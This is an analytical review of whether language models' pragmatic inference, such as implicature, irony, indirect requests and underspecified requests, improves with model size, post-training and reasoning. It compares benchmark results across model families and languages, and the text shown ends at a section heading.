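# Does Pragmatic Inference in Language Models Improve with Scale?

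## What pragmatic inference is and what counts as scale

Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker means when the words alone do not settle it. Linguists distinguish it from semantics, which deals with what words and sentences mean regardless of who says them. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for language models. Semantic competence covers word meaning, reference and how words combine to give a sentence its meaning, while pragmatic competence covers meaning that depends on context, such as hints, indirect requests, irony and politeness. Researchers have studied semantics far more. Among 15,934 papers on language models from four large conferences between 2023 and 2025, Fang and colleagues counted 3,551 that studied semantic competence directly and 560 (3.5%) that studied pragmatic competence.

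Users still rely on pragmatic inference, because they type to an assistant much as they would talk to a colleague. Suppose a user writes, "Can you book us a table for next Saturday, somewhere reasonable? My mother will be in her wheelchair." An assistant can get this wrong in at least four ways.

Suppose a user asks a language model, "Can you book a restaurant?" and mentions a wheelchair. The user doesn't ask for step-free access, but the remark about the wheelchair has no point unless they want it. Something a speaker conveys without saying it is called an implicature. A model that misses this one might book a restaurant at the top of a staircase. The request itself works in a similar way, since "Can you book" has the form of a question about ability, but the user wants a booking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives "Could you close the door?" as an example of the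 same thing.

A request is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. For example, "next Saturday" means the coming Saturday to some English speakers and the one after to others. If an assistant asked to book something for "next Saturday" picks a reading without saying so, it has perhaps an even chance of booking the right day.

The model might book a table for two at nine o'clock when five people wanted to eat at six, because the message didn't include the number of people or the time. A request is underspecified when it is clear as far as it goes but leaves out information needed to carry it out as its author wants.

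The meaning of a request is contested when informed people disagree about it, or when its author had no settled intention on the point. The word "reasonable" could be contested in either way. The user may be splitting the bill with a brother who has a much lower figure in mind, or may never have thought of a figure.

One way to tell the four apart is to ask what would resolve each one. For the wheelchair, the message and some knowledge of the world are enough. For "next Saturday", the user already has a day in mind and could identify it in one word. The number of diners is a fact the assistant doesn't have. The user may also be able to say what "reasonable" means, but they might be deciding while they reply, and the brother need not accept their answer. The boundaries between the four are not sharp. If the user has a private limit of £30 a head and nobody else has a say, "reasonable" is merely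 underspecified.

Ambiguity and underspecification are the pair that people most easily confuse. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a request ambiguous when it is unclear which problem the user is posing, and underspecified when the problem is clear but the user has left out something needed to solve it. In their formal definition, a request is underspecified if the complete states of affairs that fit what the user has said do not all lead to the same answer. For instance, knowing only that an animal can swim leaves both penguin and dolphin possible. The degree of underspecification is the smallest number of further facts that would settle the answer, whatever those facts turned out to be.

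Huang and colleagues note that missing information is harder to notice than ambiguity, which tends to show in the wording. A model can fill the gap with an assumption and answer confidently. Their definition of missing information is a little narrow for assistants, because it covers gaps in the facts of the case but not in the user's intentions. An assistant booking a restaurant table, for example, needs to know the diner's preferred time as much as the headcount.

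### How a hearer gets from words to meaning

The standard account of implicature comes from the British philosopher H. P. Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observes that conversation is normally a joint effort with some shared purpose. Speakers therefore expect one another to follow a cooperative principle, which is to contribute what that purpose requires at each point in the exchange. Grice places four groups of maxims under this principle.

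- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. A referee writing about a candidate for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and attendance. Readers conclude that the candidate is no good at philosophy.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for. When someone calls a person who has just betrayed them "a fine friend", the remark is so plainly untrue that listeners take the opposite.
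- **Relation:** be relevant. A driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver can infer that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage may be open and selling petrol.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly. If a reviewer avoids the word "sang" and writes that a singer produced sounds closely matching the score, readers suspect that the performance was dreadful.

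In several of these cases the speaker appears to break a maxim, and the hearer looks for a belief that would make the remark cooperative after all. The wheelchair sentence works like this. Taken literally, it is a stray fact about somebody's mother. The user has given no sign of having changed the subject, and the remark is relevant only if it bears on the choice of restaurant. The user can also expect the assistant to see this, and has done nothing to block the conclusion. So the user means that the restaurant must be accessible. (The Rational Speech Act model, a later development, puts this kind of reasoning into probabilities.)

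Grice designed his maxims for exchanging information and acknowledged that they needed broadening to cover attempts to direct other people's actions, such as requests to an assistant. This extension is reasonable because his own analogies were practical. In one, a person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

Implicatures depend on context to different degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she conveys that she is not by replying, "I have to work." If Alan had asked what she was doing that day, the same words would have conveyed something else. Grice called implicatures like this particularized. "Some athletes smoke" suggests "not all athletes smoke" in a wide range of settings, which makes it a generalized implicature. It is specifically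 a scalar implicature, an inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. Context can still cancel it, as when the speaker adds "indeed, all do", or change it. In reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", the same sentence conveys that the speaker does not know.

The distinction matters for testing because a model might get "some, so not all" right just from how "some" and "all" are used together in text, without using any information about the situation. It could hardly infer what a speaker means by "I have to work" that way.

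A well-known criticism of Grice's theory is that it predicts too many inferences. "Several athletes smoke" is also stronger than "Some athletes smoke", so by the same reasoning a speaker who says "some" should be denying "several", but people rarely mean that. Test designers therefore cannot work out the right answer from the maxims alone; they need evidence of what people infer. The theory also assumes that speakers cooperate, which courtroom witnesses and prisoners under interrogation may not do. This assumption fits ordinary requests to an assistant better.

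Another difficulty is that a remark often fits several things the speaker could have meant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. A commentator who calls Iraq "Bush's Vietnam" may mean that America lost, or that its reasons for going to war were misguided. Grice accepted something like this, holding that an implicature is indeterminate when the list of possible explanations is open. Better listeners do not converge on the right interpretation of such remarks, because there may not be one.

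### What grows when a model "scales"

"Scale" can refer to several quantities. One is the number of parameters, the values inside a model that training adjusts. Another is the amount of text the model is trained on. Together these largely determine the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and match human preferences, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A model can also use more computation when responding, by writing out intermediate reasoning, known as chain-of-thought, before it answers.

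Each of these could plausibly improve pragmatic inference in a different way. More text contains more conversations to learn from. Post-training can reward responses that people wanted over responses that fit only the letter of a request, and chain-of-thought lets a model work through something like Grice's steps explicitly. A finding that larger models do better does not show which of these caused the improvement.

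Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show that models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ in general capability. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text and does not depend on the later reinforcement-learning stage. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's data show two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, with nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. The difference arose after pretraining. Even this unusually clean comparison does not separate the effect of post-training from that of reasoning time, because OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering.

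Outsiders have less information than that about most leading models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual Stanford-led scoring of what developers disclose, gave companies an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data and training computation among the subjects companies are most opaque about. On Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* page, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI score zero for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size. Competition is one reason companies disclose so little. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's own loss figures in November 2026 and acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that they show rivals where OpenAI stands.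 The new disclosures can't be compared across companies, since each measures loss on its own private code, and loss on code is only weak evidence of how a model handles hints.

Guessing a model's size from its ability does not work well either. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, stated that people tend to overestimate how much computation goes into the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run.

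When a company's new model interprets requests better than its predecessor, the two may differ in parameter count, data, post-training and reasoning time, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each difference contributed. Openly released model families with several sizes allow a fairer test, because the training recipe stays roughly constant while the parameter count changes, but researchers usually run such tests on models far smaller than the ones people use.

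### Four ways of measuring it

A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so a researcher can check which of two continuations is more probable. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after sentences such as "The movie is good". This method does not require the model to understand instructions. But probability also depends on how long and how common a string is, regardless of its meaning, and developers of closed models limit access to these probabilities.

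A model's probabilities and its answers to direct questions can also disagree. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that models' explicit judgments about language were worse than their probabilities, so a wrong answer did not prove that a model lacked the knowledge. Cho found the opposite for scalar implicature in small open models, where direct questions gave higher accuracy in nearly every setting. The two measures correlated only weakly, mostly between 0.10 and 0.25. It is hard to argue from these results that either one measures a model's true competence.

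In multiple-choice tests, the model reads a short story and picks the best interpretation from a list. Scoring is easy, but the list helps the model, which may recognise an implied meaning it would never have produced itself. The models Cho tested scored substantially higher when they saw both interpretations side by side than when they judged one at a time. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) reran its items with the story removed or its sentences scrambled, to check whether models needed the context at all. *MultiPragEval* (2024) included questions for which no listed interpretation was right, and the weaker models' scores fell sharply.

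The scoring rule also matters. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave four models the same pragmatic items and extracted answers in five ways, including free writing, the probability of each option's text and the probability of its label. Results changed with the method, and no method was best for every model. The choice seemed to matter more for the models that did worse overall. Part of an apparent improvement in interpretation with scale may therefore be an improvement in handling the test format.

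In graded free-text tests, the model states in its own words what the speaker meant, or simply replies, and a person or a program grades the result. This removes the hints that a list of options provides but makes the answers harder to grade. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 57 papers and found that automatic scores dominate, although measures such as word overlap with a reference answer miss qualities like politeness, which still require human raters. Only 11 of the 57 papers covered any language other than English. A model could also explain the wheelchair remark perfectly in a test and still fail to act on it, by booking the upstairs restaurant.

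**Observed behaviour.** The researcher gives the model a task and watches what it does, including whether it asks a clarifying question, one meant to find out what a request means or what it leaves out. This comes closest to what users care about, but a model can reach a good outcome through a bad process. Huang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter model medical cases with much of the patient's information withheld and allowed it no questions. It still chose the right option in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the set, compared with 86% to 91% with full information. Scoring only final answers would credit the model with knowing things it had never found out, so Huang and colleagues separately record whether the information a model has gathered is enough to determine the answer. A bad outcome is also hard to interpret, because the model may have understood the request and then failed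 at the task.

### Specification risk

Specification risk is the risk that a system does something unwanted because the stated request or goal omits or misstates what its author wanted. The dinner message omits the number of guests. If it asked for "the cheapest place in town" when the user wanted good value, it would misstate the user's wish. In either case, an assistant could follow the message exactly and still arrange a dinner the user didn't want. The term does not cover a system that works out what its user wants and then does something else, since a fuller or more accurate request would not have prevented that. The harm from a flawed request depends on how much the assistant does before anyone checks. A user can turn down a suggested restaurant but may not get back a deposit the assistant has already paid.

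## How implicature understanding changes with model size and training

Much of the work on this question reuses or disputes a test that Ruis, Khan and colleagues introduced in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) and extended in 2023, after GPT-4 came out. The test has 600 short exchanges in which one person asks a yes-or-no question and the other answers indirectly. For example, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says that he has to work. Each exchange has two versions, one ending "which means no" and the other ending "which means yes". A model gets the item right if it gives the correct version the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and people who took the test averaged 86.2%.

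Base models scored about 60% at best. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 57.7%, BLOOM, with 176 billion, scored 54.2%, and OPT, with only 13 billion, scored 61.0%, so size made no visible difference among these models.

Post-training on many tasks helped only when developers wrote a new instruction for every example, rather than one for each dataset. Two models trained with one instruction per dataset scored 55.6% and 60.8%, while the best models trained with one per example mostly scored above 70%. Models trained the second way included four from OpenAI, which are Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest. OpenAI had not published their sizes, but the researchers knew their order. Accuracy rose at each step, from 56.5% to 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3%. No other series improved significantly with size when the prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-4 scored 81.8%.

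With worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of Cohere's largest instruction-trained model, which has 52 billion parameters, rose from 60.2% to 72.8% with one example and 75.4% with five. A single example is unlikely to teach a model what an implicature is, and accuracy did not fall when Ruis and colleagues gave the examples random answers. The examples seem mainly to show the model that the text should end in yes or no. GPT-3 also improved, to 68.7% with five examples, so some of the original gap between base models and people came from the format. The format explains the rest less easily. With five examples, the base model that Cohere had instruction-trained to make its 52-billion-parameter model scored only 65.1%, 10.3 points below the instruction-trained version.

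Ruis and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy. They divided the difference in accuracy between the two largest models in a series by the difference in their size, and assumed accuracy would keep rising at that rate. GPT-3 gained about 0.04 percentage points per billion parameters between 6.7 billion and 175 billion. Cohere's instruction-trained series gained about 0.15 points per billion between 6 billion and 52 billion. At those rates, GPT-3 would reach human accuracy at 642 billion parameters and Cohere's series at 125 billion.

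Two points cannot show whether a relationship is linear, because a straight line fits any two points. The Cohere models' scores of 68.6% and 75.4% give an estimate of 125 billion parameters if accuracy rises by a fixed amount with each extra billion, but about 1.5 trillion if it rises by a fixed amount each time the model doubles in size. The estimate also depends on the prompt. With 15 worked examples instead of five, the straight-line method gives roughly 145 billion for Cohere's series and more than 1.1 trillion for GPT-3. The extrapolation also assumes that only size changes, although developers were changing their training data and methods every year.

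With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 reached the human average. It scored 86.5% when the five examples in the prompt included their reasoning, compared with 82.0% when they did not. Without the reasoning, it had misread one exchange under all six wordings of the prompt: "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" followed by "You can't rely on it." The reply implies that there is a bus. After writing out that the bus might exist but be unreliable, GPT-4 answered correctly under five of the six wordings. Weaker models did not benefit in the same way. Davinci fell from 74.5% to 67.3%, and Ada fell to 15%, which is so far below chance that it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

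The gains also differed between kinds of implicature. The researchers labelled 47 items as generalized ("Do you know all these people?" "Some.") and 94 as particularized ("Want to stay for a nightcap?" "I've gotta get up early."), which a model cannot answer from the usual meaning of a word like "some". With five plain examples, GPT-4 beat Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model by ten points on the generalized items, 87% to 77%, but by only one point on the particularized ones, 71% to 70%. When GPT-4 reasoned first, its score on the particularized items rose to 82%, compared with 83% for people. There were few items, but an eleven-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

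### Wider tests and weaker patterns

Indirect answers to yes-or-no questions are a narrow sample of pragmatic inference. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* covered seven phenomena: white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour, flouted maxims, and coherence between sentences. In one irony item, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father remarks how pleasant it is. The model has to choose what he meant from four options.

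Of the seven models tested, the three with under a billion parameters performed no better than chance, and accuracy jumped above that size. But Flan-T5 and Tk-Instruct, which both have 3 billion parameters, got clearly different results, so training mattered too. The study was not designed to separate the effects of size and training. Models did worst on humour, irony and flouted maxims. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the strongest, was only 55% accurate at picking the punchline that people prefer. When the larger models were wrong, they usually chose the literal reading.

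Shuffling the words of the stories lowered the best models' scores only slightly, except on metaphor. A person reading a scrambled story would probably lose track of who did what. The models may have been relying on which words appeared, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model has followed the situation.

*PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 28,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 tasks covering implicature, presupposition (what a speaker takes for granted) and reference. Average scores for the nine models suggested a link with size, but the researchers found it too inconsistent to conclude that scale produces pragmatic ability. Even the largest models were easily misled. In two tasks built from the same figurative sentences, models judged fairly well whether a second speaker agreed with the first, but scored about 13 points lower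 when asked whether the second speaker's "yes" was sarcastic. People scored about the same on both. In another set of tasks, models scored about 20 points lower when a hint explained why the wrong answer was wrong than when it explained why the right answer was right, apparently because they were drawn to the words in the hint.

Sravanthi and colleagues found that instruction training brought the 11-billion-parameter T5 close to human level on many tasks, but that among larger models, base and chat versions did about equally well. The result for larger models seems to conflict with the ten-point gain from instruction training at Cohere, but the scoring may explain some of the difference. The benchmark score for each model and task is the best result from several prompting methods, some with worked examples and some without. This helps base models most, because worked examples make up for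 their trouble with the format.

### Following models through training

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the same models at successive stages of training, rather than only comparing finished models, to see when the ability appears. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, first as base models, then after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and then after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. They also tested four small Qwen3 base models, for a total of 22 model versions.

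Their test, ALTPRAG, requires an explanation instead of a yes or no. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The other could reply that they've been slacking off and need to catch up, or could say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, but the second is playful and assumes some familiarity. The model has to explain what a speaker would intend by one of the replies and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 compares the explanation with a reference answer and marks it out of ten. In a separate exercise, GPT-4.1 picks the better of two models' explanations.

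Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and models generally scored 8 or more after DPO. Size also mattered. The 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion-parameter version, which was trained on the same text, in 66% of comparisons. The table shows the share of comparisons that the more heavily trained version of each model won.

| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT | DPO against base |
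|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE 7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

Each stage of training improved on the last, except in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, whose base version beat its SFT version. In both families, the largest model gained the least from SFT and the most from DPO. Two families are a small sample, but the SFT pattern fits the finding in *PUB* that instruction training helps small models more.

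Yu and colleagues also credit the amount of training text. Their best evidence is that a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 6.48, while the OLMo-2 base model with 7 billion scored 6.13. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the OLMo-2 model on 4 trillion. The models also come from different developers and differ in the quality of their training text, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra tokens contributed.

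### Why the two studies disagree

Ruis and colleagues concluded that pragmatic understanding had not yet emerged from text prediction alone, while Yu and colleagues concluded that much of it had. They may have measured different things. A mark of 6 out of 10 is not comparable with an accuracy near 60%, and the marking is fairly generous. In one published example, a guest arrives two hours late to a dinner party and jokes about being "fashionably late". A base model explained the joke as an expression of gratitude, and GPT-4.1 still gave that explanation 5 out of 10.

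The measure does not explain the disagreement, though, because newer base models also do better on the older yes-or-no test, which Yu and colleagues ran on them. Without any worked examples, the three OLMo-2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 63.8%, six points more than GPT-3, which has almost 300 times as many parameters. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better pretraining, but some newer models may also have seen the exchanges before, since they come from a dataset published in 2020. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the claim that base models barely beat chance was true of the models of 2022 but no longer holds for base models in general.

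### How far to trust the ALTPRAG scores

GPT-4o wrote both the dialogues and the reference explanations for ALTPRAG, and GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the models' answers. A model could therefore score well either by understanding the speaker or by writing explanations like GPT-4o's. Post-training changes a model's style as well as its abilities, so the rise from 6 to 8 could reflect both.

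Three of the researchers, all trained in pragmatics, reviewed every item GPT-4o produced and kept only the 650 of 1,298 that all three approved. They used each of these twice, once for each reply, to get 1,300 items. To check GPT-4.1's marking, they also had two people rate a sample of the models' answers. For marks out of ten, the correlation between GPT-4.1 and the people was between 0.65 and 0.85, depending on the stage of training. For choosing the better of two answers, their agreement beyond chance was between 0.56 and 0.73, where 1 would be perfect, and it was lowest for base against SFT. The sample had only 50 items for each stage or comparison, and the check did not cover the references.

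Another choice makes the base models look better. GPT-4.1 could mark nonsensical answers as invalid, and the averages exclude invalid answers. Base models often produce such answers, so their average of 6 covers only the answers that made sense. The researchers also used a prompt designed to draw helpful, assistant-like answers from base models. Both choices are reasonable for measuring what a base model can do at its best, but they make the average a poor guide to what it would do in ordinary use.

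Of these problems, leaving out nonsense narrows the gap between base and post-trained models, while rewarding GPT-4o's style probably widens it. The ranking of the training stages seems sound, since DPO won at least 80% of comparisons with the base model in every case, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

### Size, post-training and theory of mind

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026), which did not use an AI judge, found a smaller benefit from post-training. The study tested 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from 16 datasets on pragmatics and 22 on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The researchers treated the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer, so a well-written explanation could not improve its score.

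They then estimated the separate effects of size and post-training across both kinds of test. Models above 32 billion parameters did better than those between 8 and 32 billion, which did better than smaller ones. These two steps in size had effects of 0.20 and 0.26 in the units of the regression, and post-training had an effect of 0.11. All three estimates were clearly above zero. This analysis is the most direct attempt so far to hold one factor constant while estimating the other, but it sorts models into only three sizes and treats all post-training alike, whether or not that training used human preferences. Scoring by probability may also miss some of what post-training adds.

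The study mainly aimed to find out whether models use the same internal machinery for pragmatics and theory of mind. In Grice's account, a hearer works out an implicature by asking what the speaker must believe or want, which suggests a connection. Across the 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so the correlation alone proves little. But after allowing for size and post-training, theory-of-mind scores still predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on two tests of general language ability did.

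Tsvilodub and colleagues also intervened inside 20 of the models. They looked for units that were more active during stories about people's beliefs than during matched stories about, for example, an out-of-date bus timetable. They then switched off the units with the largest difference, up to 1% of the model's total. Accuracy fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics, but only slightly more than when they switched off the same number of units that had shown no difference. For pragmatics, the drop was 0.30, which was 0.07 larger than in the comparison. Switching off the belief-related units also made the models worse at keeping track of objects in a story. What theory of mind and pragmatics share may therefore partly be a general ability to keep track of where people and things are.

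Switching units off did not affect small and large models reliably differently. If larger models had moved from surface cues to reasoning about minds, they might depend more on those units. The study found no sign of such a change, but its estimates were too uncertain to rule one out.

### Training a model for pragmatics

General post-training teaches many things at once, so studies that train models specifically on implied meaning give a better idea of what training can add at a fixed size. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data it generated itself. The model wrote and rated short scenarios, each with a question and an answer, and the researchers discarded the lower-rated half. They then prompted the model to solve the remaining problems by comparing what the speaker said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. They kept the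 solutions that reached an acceptable answer and trained the model on them without the prompt, so that it would learn to make the comparison without being told to. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, again as judged by the model.

On three tests scored by accuracy, this training added an average of 5.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 5.5 for the 14-billion-parameter version. On one of them, the yes-or-no test of Ruis and colleagues, the larger model rose from 82.7% to 86.5%, just above the human average of 86.2%. Its average over three training runs was 85.1%, which suggests that it roughly matched people. Even before the training, it had equalled GPT-4's 2023 score. Qwen3 can reason before answering and wrote out its answers, so its results are only loosely comparable with those of older models. Still, 14 billion parameters is far fewer than the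 125 billion predicted by the more optimistic of the two straight lines.

More than half of the improvement did not depend on comparing what was said with what might have been said. When Park and colleagues repeated the procedure with a general instruction to think about the meaning in context, the 14-billion-parameter model gained an average of 3.0 points. The comparison therefore added about 2.5 more, most of it on a test of metonymy, where a speaker names one thing to refer to another connected with it.

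On the questions covering several phenomena, the number of answers that missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and the number that stuck to the literal meaning fell from 30 to 15. But inferences that the story did not support did not become less common. For an assistant, reading too much into a request can do as much harm as reading too little. For example, a model that treats every remark as a hint might cancel a restaurant booking because the user mentioned being tired.

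Training on implied meaning does not always carry over to new tests. *Understand the Implication* (2025) assembled about 66,000 examples for training models to write out their reasoning about implicatures. When Park and colleagues applied that method to the smaller Qwen3 model, its score rose 2.5 points on the yes-or-no test but fell 3.6 points on the questions covering several phenomena. The training examples include altered versions of the exchanges in the yes-or-no test. If Park and colleagues had used only that test, the model's understanding would have seemed to improve.

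### What size alone accounts for

Comparisons within a model family give the fairest evidence on size. On the yes-or-no test, the Qwen3 base models, all trained on the same amount of text, scored 63.8% with 0.6 billion parameters, 67.3% with 1.7 billion and 69.5% with 4 billion, a gain of about two points per doubling in size. Cohere's instruction-trained models gained slightly more than two points per doubling, and GPT-3 gained about one. In the OLMo-2 family, the 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion one, even though it was trained on more text, while the 32-billion one scored higher than both.

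At two points per doubling in model size, matching the ten points that Cohere gained from instruction training would take five doublings, or a model 32 times as large. Matching the 4.5 points that GPT-4 gained from reasoning first would take more than two doublings. These conversions are rough because the studies used different numbers of worked examples and gains must shrink as scores approach the human level. They still show roughly how little size contributes compared with instruction training or reasoning first. Size may matter more on other kinds of test. On the questions covering several phenomena, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the 8-billion one by eight points before any special training, compared with two points on the yes-or-no test.

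Model size is a poor guide to pragmatic ability when comparing models from different families. Park and colleagues also tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion parameters, and Google's much smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Before special training, GPT-OSS scored 74.3% on the yes-or-no test and Gemma scored 82.3%, though the researchers had set GPT-OSS to reason only briefly, which probably reduced its accuracy. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls model size an important predictor of pragmatic competence. That holds within a family, but size would not help someone choose between these two models. Sorting models into broad size classes has the same weakness. In *PILAPS* (2026), for example, the "large" group includes every model of undisclosed size.

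Larger models also do better partly because they use what they know without help. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a short summary of Grice's theory in the prompt and asked models to apply it. Accuracy rose in every model they tested, by up to 9.6 points, with no change in size or training. *DRInQ* (2026) found that similar prompts helped small models most. Accuracy rose from 41% to 73% for GPT-5-nano and from 71% to 81% for the larger GPT-5-mini, but hardly changed for still larger models. The gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini shrank from 30 points to 8, so most of the apparent effect of size between these two models was a difference in whether they made the inference unprompted. Users seldom include such guidance in their requests, so in practice they would still notice the full 30-point gap.

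## Whether the gains hold in natural conversation and across languages

Most of the tests described so far use short English exchanges written to illustrate one kind of inference. In real conversation, the clue to what a remark means may come several turns earlier, and many remarks imply nothing. In 2026, researchers tested models on longer dialogue, on recorded speech and in other languages. Larger models still often did better, but much less consistently than on the short English tests.

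### From written scenarios to television dialogue

*PILAPS*, which appeared in November 2026, compares the same eight models on different kinds of material. It has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Chinese. In each language, 165 items are short scenarios that researchers wrote for testing, 718 are brief yes-or-no exchanges like those of Ruis and colleagues, and 60 are longer passages from a television comedy (*The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese).

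Both the written scenarios and the television passages cover humour, irony and flouted maxims. In one television item, a friend asks a man with a stiff neck whether he has considered massage. The man replies that he relishes the idea of a stranger rubbing oil all over him. The model has to choose what he meant from four options, including that he is looking forward to it. In the humour items, it has to choose the right punchline from five.

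The table shows average accuracy on these three phenomena when models gave only the number of their answer. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to a minimum. Guessing would score about 23% on the television passages.

| | Written, English | Television, English | Written, Chinese | Television, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 98.6% | 86.7% | 95.9% | 90.0% |
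| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 70.6% | 84.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 50.6% | 74.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 39.4% | 57.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67.9% | 40.6% | 54.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.9% | 35.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 34.8% | 28.9% |
| Native speakers | – | 76.7% | – | 82.5% |

Every model did worse on the television passages than on the scenarios, in both languages. Llama-3.3-70B's lead over Llama-3-8B also shrank, from 24 points on the English scenarios to 6 on the English passages. In Chinese, the 70B model led by 20 points on the scenarios but trailed by 3 on the passages, where it did no better than chance. Llama 3.3 is also a later generation than Llama 3, so size may not explain all of its lead on the scenarios.

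Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B make a fairer pair because they belong to the same generation. The larger model's lead fell from 20 points to 11 in English but rose from 17 to 22 in Chinese. With only 60 passages in each language, these differences are uncertain, and the researchers did not test whether size matters less for one kind of item than the other. Gains on written scenarios can carry over to dialogue, though they did not with Llama.

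Gemini-3.5-Flash scored above the native speakers on all three English phenomena: 78% against 66% on humour, 95% against 85% on irony, and 87% against 79% on flouted maxims. The human figures come from ten people at the University of Cambridge, who each answered 20 items per phenomenon and were told to give their first natural interpretation. Humour is the weakest part of the comparison, because the correct answer is the punchline from the original script. The researchers changed the characters' names and condensed the background but kept the wording of the dialogue, so a model trained on the script could have memorised the line. Memorisation would help less with irony and flouted maxims, because the researchers wrote those answer options themselves. The safest conclusion is that a strong model can interpret edited comedy dialogue about as well as educated native speakers.

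The written scenarios no longer distinguish between the strongest models. They come from the same collection as the 2022 seven-phenomenon test. In 2025, Sato and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o might already have reached its practical limit there, because some of the remaining problems may have no definitive answer.

For some small models too, scores on short exchanges poorly predict scores on longer ones. Gemma-4-E4B scored 82.3% when Park and colleagues ran the yes-or-no test. In *PILAPS*, it scored 77% on the English yes-or-no exchanges but only 29% on the English television passages. Larger models did not consistently score higher on the yes-or-no exchanges. Qwen3 scored 75% with 4 billion parameters, 67% with 8 billion and 73% with 32 billion, although the smallest was a later version. Llama-3-8B scored 70%, five points more than Llama-3.3-70B.

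### Telephone conversations and withdrawn implications

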